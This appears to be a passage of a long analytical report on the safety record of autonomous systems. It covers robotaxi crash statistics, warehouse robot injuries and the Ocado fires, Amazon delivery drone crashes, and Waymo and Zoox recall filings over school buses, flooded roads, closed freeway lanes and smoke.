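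Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. Left turns across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, at 23–46% of the human share, and so did single-vehicle crashes, at 19–56%. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

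The language model assigned the right crash type only 74% of the time, though Jang's checks suggest its errors make single-vehicle crashes look more common than they are. A bigger limitation is that the share of each crash type doesn't measure how often cars crash. A company whose cars crash ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix of crashes as one whose cars hardly ever crash. The data are also mostly about Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents even under the broader of Jang's two definitions.

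Driverless trucks have driven far fewer miles than Waymo's cars. A hundred trucks each driving 1,000 miles a day would take seven and a half years to reach 275 million miles. Waymo's record can't substitute for truck data, because it describes cars on city streets, while trucks such as Aurora's drive mainly on freeways and take much longer to stop. The safety case for trucks still has to rest mainly on simulation, track tests and engineering arguments.

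### Why ordinary miles say little about crises

A citywide emergency can make cars across the local fleet fail for the same reason. A blackout that affects 1,000 cars is therefore much closer to one test than to 1,000, so the sample size is the number of emergencies rather than the number of cars.

Suppose a fleet has been through three citywide emergencies without serious harm. If it fails in a share p of emergencies, the chance of three successes is (1 − p)³, which is 5% when p is 63%. So at 95% confidence, we can't rule out that the system fails in more than half of all emergencies. Ten successes would lower that 63% limit to 26%. Showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 emergencies without a failure, and below 1% takes 299. Even these figures assume that the emergencies are alike, but an earthquake and a wildfire test a fleet in different ways.

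A sharp rise in crashes during a short emergency would also be invisible in the averages. At its recent pace, Waymo drives roughly 90,000 miles in the San Francisco area in 12 hours. If its injury rate rose tenfold during a 12-hour emergency, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 0.6, too few to detect in the full record's total of 183.

Waymo's comparison includes a car that stops in the road only if something then hits it, so a blocked ambulance is left out, as the closed-lane incidents are. More miles would not help, because such incidents would still be excluded.

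News reports record obstructions but can't provide a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 media-reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. More than half of the months had none, and incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the database. A rise in such reports could mean that the cars are getting worse, that there are more of them, or that journalists have become more interested. The researchers had to add mileage from California's records to tell these explanations apart.

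A better record of how robotaxis behave in emergencies would list every declared emergency in a city where they operate, including those in which nothing went wrong. For each emergency, it would give the number of robotaxis on the road, how many stopped where they shouldn't and how long each of those took to move. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place. That would greatly improve estimates of ordinary crash rates, but monthly totals wouldn't show how many miles the cars drove during a fire that lasted an afternoon.

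### The argument that delay costs lives

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each month of delay in deploying them means deaths and injuries that they would have prevented. Waymo estimated in early 2026 that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, taking them off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, says in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

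Driverless cars don't have to be perfect for the argument for releasing them to hold. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled two policies, one that released cars only slightly safer than human drivers and another that waited years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in some city. Cars that are 10% safer, released now and never improved, would save 10 lives a year if they did all the driving. Waiting five years for cars that are 90% safer would mean 50 more deaths during the wait, but would then save 80 more lives each year than the first policy, making up the difference within a year. Early release saves more lives overall only if the cars keep improving after release, as real ones usually do, or if waiting does little to improve them.

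The estimate of one crash every eight days also assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If Waymo's passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the cars replace only about half as many human miles, so the benefit falls by about half. If they would have taken a train or stayed at home, there may be no benefit. Waymo says overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes than it prevented. This understates its case for trips that replace human driving. At a crash rate 82% lower, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced to cancel the benefit.

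The argument also assumes that safety on today's streets will carry over to new cities, faster roads and later software, and that one fault won't cause many deaths at once. Releasing cars too early can itself cause delay. Teoh and colleagues point out that a single crash was enough to shut down Uber's programme, when a test car killed a pedestrian, and that the same happened to Cruise when one of its cars dragged another pedestrian.

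The argument is strong for Waymo's existing service on city streets, where a general ban would probably lead to more injuries even if the true benefit is half of what Waymo claims. It is much weaker as an objection to limited restrictions. Keeping driverless cars off the road for the few hours of a wildfire gives up very little of their everyday safety benefit, because they would drive so few miles in that time. California's freeway ban prevents more driving, but Waymo hasn't yet published a freeway comparison that would show whether the ban increases or reduces deaths.

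## Injuries, fires and crashes recorded in warehouses and drone delivery

US employers have to log every work injury that needs more than first aid and the hours their staff worked. Robotic warehouses therefore have years of injury rates, whereas most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage. The standard rate is injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, calculated as the number of injuries times 200,000, divided by the hours worked. Most of the evidence concerns Amazon, which accounts for 37% of US warehouse employment according to NELP (2024), a labour advocacy group.

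### Fewer lost days, more strains

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, defined as those that made someone miss work, were 40% less common in warehouses with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77% more common.

Both results fit the way robots change the job. When robots bring the shelves, workers no longer walk for miles or haul heavy loads, but they stand in one place and repeat the same reach all day, faster than before. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" but described picking targets two to three times as high as at traditional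 sites. According to Carrier Management, an earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal found a bigger gap, with targets of about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones. That cuts the time per item from about 36 seconds to as little as 9.

To test whether pace was to blame, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. During these periods, strains increased more than other injuries did, and the gap was larger at robotic sites than at traditional ones. A rush of inexperienced temporary staff could explain extra injuries at both kinds of site, but it less easily explains the larger gap at robotic sites.

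This is good evidence that pace matters, but the headline percentages are associations, and robotic sites may differ from traditional ones in other ways. The data also end in 2020, before Amazon introduced most of its robotic arms.

### Why the injury counts disagree

Other comparisons show much higher injury rates at warehouses with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at its other sites, according to OnLabor. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Reveal analysed records from more than 150 warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at those with robots.

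Much of the disagreement comes from injuries that put workers on lighter duties rather than off work. Burtch and colleagues count these injuries as non-severe, while the union coalition counts them as serious.

| What happens to the injured worker | Burtch and colleagues | Union coalition | Amazon's lost-time rate | Amazon's recordable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses work | Severe | Serious | Counted | Counted |
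| Moves to light duty | Non-severe | Serious | Not counted | Counted |
| Gets treatment, keeps the same job | Non-severe | Not serious | Not counted | Counted |

Suppose a traditional site has three lost-time injuries and three light-duty cases per 100 workers. If robots cut lost-time injuries by 40% and raise light-duty cases by 77%, the rates become 1.8 and 5.3. Severe injuries, which include only lost-time cases, have fallen, but the coalition's count of serious injuries, which includes both types, has risen 18%, from 6 to 7.1.

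The definitions may not explain the whole gap. These percentages would produce the 54% figure only if light-duty cases outnumbered lost-time injuries by about four to one at the traditional sites. The coalition also compared simple averages, so differences in the sites' size, age or products could have contributed to the gap.

Amazon disputes the investigations. It has called reporting categories "subjective" and objected that competitors report under different industry codes, according to The Nation (2024). In October 2026 it called the findings of the union coalition and a US Senate committee flawed and based on old data, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The comparisons of robotic and traditional sites do rely on old data, from 2020 or earlier. Amazon could settle much of the dispute by publishing current injury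 rates for each type of site.

In its newest company-wide figures, Amazon reports that its global recordable injury rate fell by 43% over the six years to 2025, and its lost-time injury rate by 70%. Both fell by 14% in the last year. These are big improvements, but the faster fall in lost-time injuries could partly reflect more use of light duty. If half of all recordable injuries involved lost time at the start, the rate of injuries without lost time has fallen by only about 16%.

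Amazon may look safer on lost time than on injuries because it often puts injured workers on light duty. The Nation cites NELP's finding that Amazon had 5.1 light-duty cases per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Light duty is often better for an injured worker than staying at home, but these cases don't count as lost time. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) found that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was still nearly twice that of other warehouses, and that 38% of its US workers were at sites where the recordable rate had risen since 2023.

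Injury rates are also higher in busy periods than the annual averages. The Senate HELP Committee obtained internal Amazon data showing a rate of more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during Prime Day 2019. Sales rushes are the most common kind of distribution shift for a warehouse, and Amazon chooses the dates of Prime Day.

### The fire at Andover

Injury rates do not measure the risk of rare events that can destroy a building. In February 2019, a fire destroyed a warehouse in Andover, England, run by the online grocer Ocado. Its robots drove on top of two grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high, and lifted groceries out of the stacks below. The grids had no aisles and no access for people.

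Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) uses camera footage to reconstruct the first hour of a fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse. An electrical arc started the fire at 1:41 am while a robot was charging. The robot's plastic lid caught light, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The detection system, which samples the air for smoke, didn't work as designed, and an engineer noticed the fire only at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Staff called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

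Ocado Group told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that by the next morning the fire had spread beyond the corner of the grid where the company thought it had been contained, and that part of the roof had collapsed. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked there over four days. They tried water jets, foam and a high-pressure lance, but the fire destroyed the whole building.

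The dense grid made the firefighters' work much harder. "This building is not meant for humans", the chief fire officer told the BBC, in remarks that Retail Week quoted. In a conventional warehouse, firefighters can use the forklift aisles between the racks. The middle of an Andover grid was 40 metres from the nearest edge, through solid stacks of groceries and packaging. The building also had no openings high up, so crews had to cut holes in the roof, according to IFSEC Global.

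IFSEC Global describes a report in The Times in which an unnamed firefighter complained that robots were still moving when crews went in. Ocado disputes this, saying a safety system stopped them as soon as the fire alarm went off. The fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's second report, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that its crews could not have saved the building given how the fire had developed. The best chance to save it was therefore in the first hour, before they arrived. The software that steered the robots doesn't seem to have contributed to the fire, and people on site made it worse by overriding a safety system that was working. Human overrides need limits too, and a sensible one for sprinklers is that nobody turns them off until the fire service agrees.

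### Three robots collide at Erith

The next fire started when three Ocado robots collided on the grid at the company's warehouse in Erith, London, on 16 July 2021. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. Robots were working there again within days.

The statement doesn't explain the collision. Path-planning proofs assume that robots report their positions correctly and stay on their planned paths, so a failure of either could have caused it. The proofs also don't cover what happens after a collision, and a crash between battery-powered machines above tonnes of packaging can start a fire.

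Ocado credits the small loss at Erith to fire protection, much of which it added after Andover. That is plausible, but the Erith fire also happened in the middle of the day, the sprinklers came on, and about 800 staff had left before firefighters arrived. Even so, around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring it under control. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) describes it as "very deep seated", much as Hampshire's crews had described the Andover fire.

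Newer grid warehouses can have smoke detectors at the charging stations that shut down both chargers and robots. Some also have water nozzles around the grid, which staff aim from a control room using infrared cameras, so nobody has to go in to put water on the fire.

### Drones that cut their power in mid-air

Amazon also delivers small packages by drone. Its current model, the MK30, takes off vertically, flies at about 67 miles an hour and drops its package from about 13 feet. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s crashed within four minutes of each other at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, explains that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed and switch off their propellers, at 217 feet in one case and 183 feet in the other.

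An object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground in less than four seconds, so a remote operator could not have done anything. The two crashes were also a common-cause failure, because both drones were running the same new software. The NTSB officially attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

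The software update is the well-supported cause, but rain is only a possible trigger because accounts of the weather conflict. According to Bloomberg, the drones were flying in light rain, and the NTSB found that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

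The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, as a backup to its lidar. They were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. In the air, neither switch would have been pushed in, so a faulty lidar reading alone would not have counted as a landing. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

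Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. The objection is partly fair, because the switches had faults of their own and nobody has tested them in this situation. But Amazon also said it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, which suggests that a single wrong reading could cause one before. A runtime monitor could also have helped by blocking the power cut if the drone had been 200 feet up a second earlier.

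Other test crashes are less worrying, because test ranges exist to find faults. Two drones collided in September 2024 during an engine-failure test, after they took off together and came too close, according to heise online's *Two Amazon delivery drones collide with construction crane in Arizona*. In February 2025, testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above an MK30 to see how the MK30 would find a safe place to land. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision that caused substantial damage.

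### Two drones hit the same crane

Two drones crashed during ordinary deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The times come from the investigators' factual reports, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 am | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's drone base |
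| 6:58 am | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstacles |
| 7:30–8:00 am | The crane goes up, to about 197 feet |
| 9:49 am | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 am | The second drone leaves the base on the same route |
| 9:58 am | The second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | The next rooftop scan is due |

Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire. The planned route was at about 200 feet, which would have left almost no clearance above the crane even if every height were exact. The ground crew had done its job, but with two scans a day, an obstacle that appears just after the first can go unnoticed for about five hours.

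The second crash was easier to prevent. The first drone stopped sending data at 9:49, more than seven minutes before the second set off. The records don't show when Amazon noticed, but a rule that holds all launches on a route when a drone stops sending data would have kept the second one at the base. The MK30 also carries an obstacle-detection system, and the factual reports don't explain why it didn't prevent either collision with the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, thought the crashes pointed to "a systemic problem". Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day, completed an internal review and planned to resume the day after, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

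### Fences, stop buttons and standards

The oldest protection in a robotic warehouse is a fence around the robot floor. Opening a gate stops the robots behind it. When something falls off a shelf, a trained worker goes in wearing a device that stops nearby robots and reroutes the others. Emergency stops can halt a single robot, a zone or the whole floor.

A device that sends a stop signal doesn't work when its battery is flat, so a safer design lets robots move only while they keep receiving an all-clear signal. Stopping the whole fleet is the surest way to protect a person on the floor, but staff may hesitate to press a button that halts every order in the building. Dividing the floor into zones that can be stopped separately makes that decision easier.

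ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), or ISO 3691-4, is the main standard for driverless vehicles in warehouses. It sets requirements for brakes, speed control, emergency stops, detecting people and preparing the area where the vehicles run. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a certification company, explains that each safety function must reach a performance level that depends on the hazard. Level d, a common requirement for detecting people, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year could have six such failures a year. A failure only hurts someone who is in the robot's way, so a fence that keeps people out is still worth having.

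According to ISO, the standard doesn't cover severe conditions, such as extreme climates and freezers, or vehicles for public areas, such as delivery robots on pavements. A certificate therefore doesn't show how a robot would behave in a building full of smoke.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers robot arms, including those that sort parcels. It has two parts, one on the robot and one on the complete installation around it. An arm needs an emergency stop that people can press and a separate protective stop that a gate or sensor can trigger. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which were previously in a separate document.

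The EU Machinery Regulation, which is legally binding, is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to either work in an enclosed area or detect people and obstacles. A supervisor must be able to receive information from them remotely and stop them. Where machines work together, a stop control must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a fleet-wide stop. An outside body must approve safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

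Warehouse operators can largely avoid that last requirement by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for this separation. This is the Simplex idea, and it works better in a warehouse than on a road because a robot that stops suddenly in a fenced aisle rarely endangers anyone.

### Near misses and halts that nobody counts

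US injury logs don't record near misses, such as a robot stopping a hand's width from a worker's leg. They also omit software faults that stop every robot in a building for an hour, unless somebody gets hurt. Customers may notice a late parcel, but they can't tell whether the delay came from stopped robots or a flat tyre on the delivery van. The Ocado fires are well documented only because they were big enough for fire brigades to attend.

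Drone records are better, since the NTSB publishes its investigations, but they have gaps too. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone cut an internet cable while leaving a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. The NTSB classed this as a "non-action event" and didn't investigate, although the Federal Aviation Administration did. There is also no way to work out a crash rate. When FLYING reported the Waco incident, Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023.

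## Recall filings: how driverless cars misjudge school buses, floods, closed roads and smoke

Recall filings record some of the near misses that crash statistics and injury logs leave out. US companies have to report a safety defect even if it has hurt nobody. NHTSA publishes each company's account but doesn't test the software fix before it goes onto the road.

| Filed | Company and number of cars | What the cars did |
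|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cruise, 950 | Pulled over after hitting a pedestrian, with her underneath |
| December 2025 | Waymo, 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too soon |
| May 2026 | Waymo, 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but didn't stop |
| June 2026 | Waymo, 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones |
| July 2026 | Zoox, 105 | Drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke |
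| November 2026 | Waymo, 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

In the four filings from December 2025 to July 2026, the companies estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A conventional recall often covers many cars whose parts turn out to be fine, but a fault in driving software is present in every car that runs that software.

Cruise issued its recall after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The car stopped at first, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over to clear the lane, which is sensible after a minor scrape, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's update made the cars stay still after a collision like this one.

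### A rule against blocking the bus

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes drove past school buses that were still loading or unloading. The cars were required to wait for school buses, but they also had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

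A new prediction can reverse a car's decision even when the rules stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software sets a penalty of 10 for passing a stopped school bus and 15 for blocking a priority vehicle, and multiplies the second penalty by the chance that the car is blocking one. If the software puts that chance at 20%, the penalty is 3 for waiting and 10 for passing, so the car waits. If an update raises the estimate to 80%, the penalty for waiting rises to 12, so the car passes the bus. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs the two rules, and it may not use penalties at all.

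In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Most of the fleet had received the new software about a week earlier. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing buses more often, and they updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations for passing buses. After the update, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus.

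Waymo reported no collisions and pointed out that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. This is weak reassurance because the sensors can't detect a child hidden behind the bus. At 20 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop. It would hit a child who stepped out five metres ahead, even if the sensors detected the child immediately.

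### Water, cones and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and carried on at a lower speed. Slowing down is a good response to a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Waymo didn't say why the car kept going. A likely explanation is that the software treated stopping on a fast road as dangerous, because another car might hit it from behind, and slowed down as a compromise. This would fit with the recall concerning only faster roads.

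The freeway recall involves a similar conflict. After the six Phoenix incidents in April, seven Waymos drove between the cones marking a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. If the software recognised the closure, it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, but Waymo didn't tell NHTSA what those hazards were. The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and rank them above those hazards. It also made the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone, which is useful because the car can respond without first having to confirm the zone.

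Only the smoke recall concerns detection alone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes an empty car that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026, hiding a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Remote assistance worked well here, perhaps because the car had already stopped and backing away was the right response.

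Zoox first strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. It said it had found no other event of this kind. But with only 105 cars, Zoox may have encountered very few smoky fire scenes. The filing doesn't include the number, so the failure rate could be an alarming one in three or a fairly good one in 1,000.

Better sensors might have prevented the smoke incident and perhaps some of the freeway incidents. They would not have helped at the flooded road, where the car had already detected the water, or at the school buses, where it had stopped or begun to stop. For those cases, engineers have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

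Driving rules ranked in a strict order of priority are easier to check than a set of penalties for breaking them, but a strict order can also go wrong. If "never pass a stopped school bus" always comes first, a car will stay put even when a fire engine behind it can't get through. A human driver might edge onto the verge to let it pass. Any exceptions to such a rule therefore need as much testing as the rule itself.

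### Most reported bus incidents came after the fix

NHTSA began investigating the school-bus problem in October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near students who were getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

Lawyers for the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Robot Report. In one case, the car passed just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall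 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Those five incidents happened in November, when Waymo was still installing the update, so some may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. That can't explain the later incidents. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

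This shows that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only two months before the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

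Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is consistent with the later incidents if most of them happened over the winter. The 12 earlier citations came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November, so zero is encouraging. But a citation requires a camera or a witness and somebody willing to issue it, so there may have been incidents that nobody cited.

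The incidents continued partly because a car can pass a school bus for several reasons. In the January case in Austin, the car stopped correctly and then acted on a remote agent's wrong answer. Changing the rule about obstruction could not have prevented that. The NTSB is also looking at an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

In the Austin case, five human drivers passed the same bus, so being better than human drivers means little in this situation.

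A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Federal investigators are treating that crash separately, and it shouldn't be counted as a result of the school-bus fault.

### Three attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes

The freeway record is worse for Waymo, because incidents followed three separate attempts to prevent them.

| Waymo's measure in 2026 | What happened afterwards |
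|---|---|
| April: restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures and a better response to them | Seven cars enter closed lanes on 18 May |
| June: recalls and updates the software, after pausing freeway driving in May | Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November: another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars enter closed lanes on 9 November |
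| November: stops freeway driving and files a new recall | Software remedy still in development |

Waymo began installing the June software on the 16th, started returning to freeways on the 25th and finished updating the fleet on the 29th. The incidents from October onwards come from the next recall filing, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted within two days of the last three incursions, which apparently involved the cars it found in a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman said "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment had made Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard. He said the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

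Waymo says the latest recall covers unusual circumstances and that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over police hand signals. The company also argues that its cars reduce injuries overall, and its record on city streets supports this.

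None of the 24 incidents in the two freeway filings ended in a collision, which is good news but limited evidence that collisions are unlikely. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, that chance could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The incidents weren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. People on foot are most at risk when a car enters a work zone at freeway speed.

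Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on three days, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Several cars running the same software probably came to the same closure and made the same mistake. If so, barring all other cars from a stretch of freeway as soon as one entered a closure could have prevented up to 12 of the 15. A person or an automated system would have had to notice the first mistake, and the other cars would have had to be barred quickly. Amazon needed a similar rule when its second drone hit the crane.

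The June update didn't make the cars reliable enough for California. It may have helped for a while or made the mistake less common, since neither filing lists an incident between 25 June and the end of September. Waymo may also have driven more freeway miles or met more closures in the autumn, but it hasn't published either number.

### What the tests missed

When engineers change driving software, they rerun situations that the old version handled correctly to check that the change hasn't broken anything. This regression testing should have had a good chance of catching the school-bus fault, because the fault first appeared with the August 2025 release.

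Waymo didn't describe its tests in the filing, so it is unclear why they missed the fault. The engineers may have judged the new predictions mainly by how well they matched the movements of other road users, and a better average score can hide a bad change in one rare situation. Or the test scenes may have ended too soon. The recalled cars often stopped correctly and set off again later, so a test that ended once the car stopped would have counted as a pass. A school-bus test needs to run until the bus has switched off its lights.

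Engineers can also test for conflicts between rules. A car with 20 main driving rules has 190 pairs of rules that might conflict. For each pair, engineers can use a simulator to feed the planner a false prediction that favors one rule, then another that favors the other, which makes 380 basic tests. In one test, a car waiting at a school bus would get a false prediction that it is blocking the bus, and engineers would check that it still waits. Many pairs would need several versions, but 380 tests are few for a company that simulates billions of miles, and even this basic set might have exposed the fault before any child was at risk.

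Waymo's check of each proposed path against traffic law should have been another safeguard, yet its cars drove past school buses with their stop arms out. The filing doesn't make clear whether the check did not apply this law, was not in use at the time, or accepted the path for some other reason.

Testing a remedy is harder than testing for a known fault, because the next incident may not look like the last one. The cars drove past signs at closed ramps in Phoenix and between cones from the next lane in the Bay Area. Software that handles both scenes could still fail where a truck hides the first few cones, or where a crew has left a wide gap for its own vehicles. A better test would use many generated closures that differ in layout, lighting and traffic, with some hidden from the engineers who write the fix.

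Waymo began returning its driverless cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the June update. The cars had been off freeways since May, so Waymo could test the new software there only in simulation, on test tracks and in cars with a trained person on board. Ruling out a rare mistake would take thousands of road closures, more than test cars are likely to encounter on real roads in a few weeks. A gradual return, starting with a small part of the fleet and the hours with the fewest closures, would have limited the number of cars exposed to any remaining fault. Waymo may have done some of this, since it wrote only that it "began to resume" on that date.

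### Narrower operating limits as a remedy

Companies can impose operating limits faster than they can develop new software. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Writing and testing software that can judge the depth of water takes much longer.

The new limits don't fix the fault. Suppose they prevent 90% of encounters with flooded fast roads. If the fleet then grows from 4,000 cars to 20,000, as Waymo plans, and each car's chance of meeting a flood stays the same, the number of encounters returns to half its original level. A limit based on weather forecasts also can't help when a water main bursts on a dry day, and a list of planned roadworks can't include a lane that police have closed after a crash.

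NHTSA didn't accept the weather limits as a complete remedy. In its reply to Waymo, it marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended filing. This seems right, since an interim limit could otherwise become permanent because nobody follows it up.

A "no freeways" limit is more dependable than a "no flooded roads" limit, which relies on a forecast. It is easy to follow and check because a map shows which roads are freeways. The Austin school district proposed a similarly clear limit when it asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. If that meant four hours on each of 180 school days, it would cover about 8% of the hours in a year. The recall filing's only remedy was a software change, but the district's limit would have been a reasonable precaution until Waymo could show that its fix worked.

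Limits also have drawbacks. When the cars can't use freeways, passengers take longer routes, and the extra miles are on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. A weather limit stops the service in storms, when some people most need a ride.

Who decides when to lift a limit may matter as much as the limit itself. Waymo itself imposed the freeway restrictions of April and May, and ended them when it was satisfied. Under California's order, it must first prove to the state that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto. Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, which could provide evidence it would not get if it withdrew completely.

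### What companies leave out

The "description of the cause" box is empty in all four filings from December 2025 to July 2026. Waymo explained the school-bus fault well elsewhere on the form, but for the flooded road it described only what the car did. For the freeway closures, Waymo wrote that the cars in the six Phoenix incidents did not recognise the ramp closure signs. But for the seven Bay Area cars it joined two possible causes with "and/or", so an outside engineer can't tell how many failed to recognise the closure and how many recognised it and drove in anyway.

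The filings also omit how often the cars responded correctly. Twelve citations could come from 500 encounters with school buses or from 50,000. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, so the company evidently had figures to compare, but it included none in the filing.

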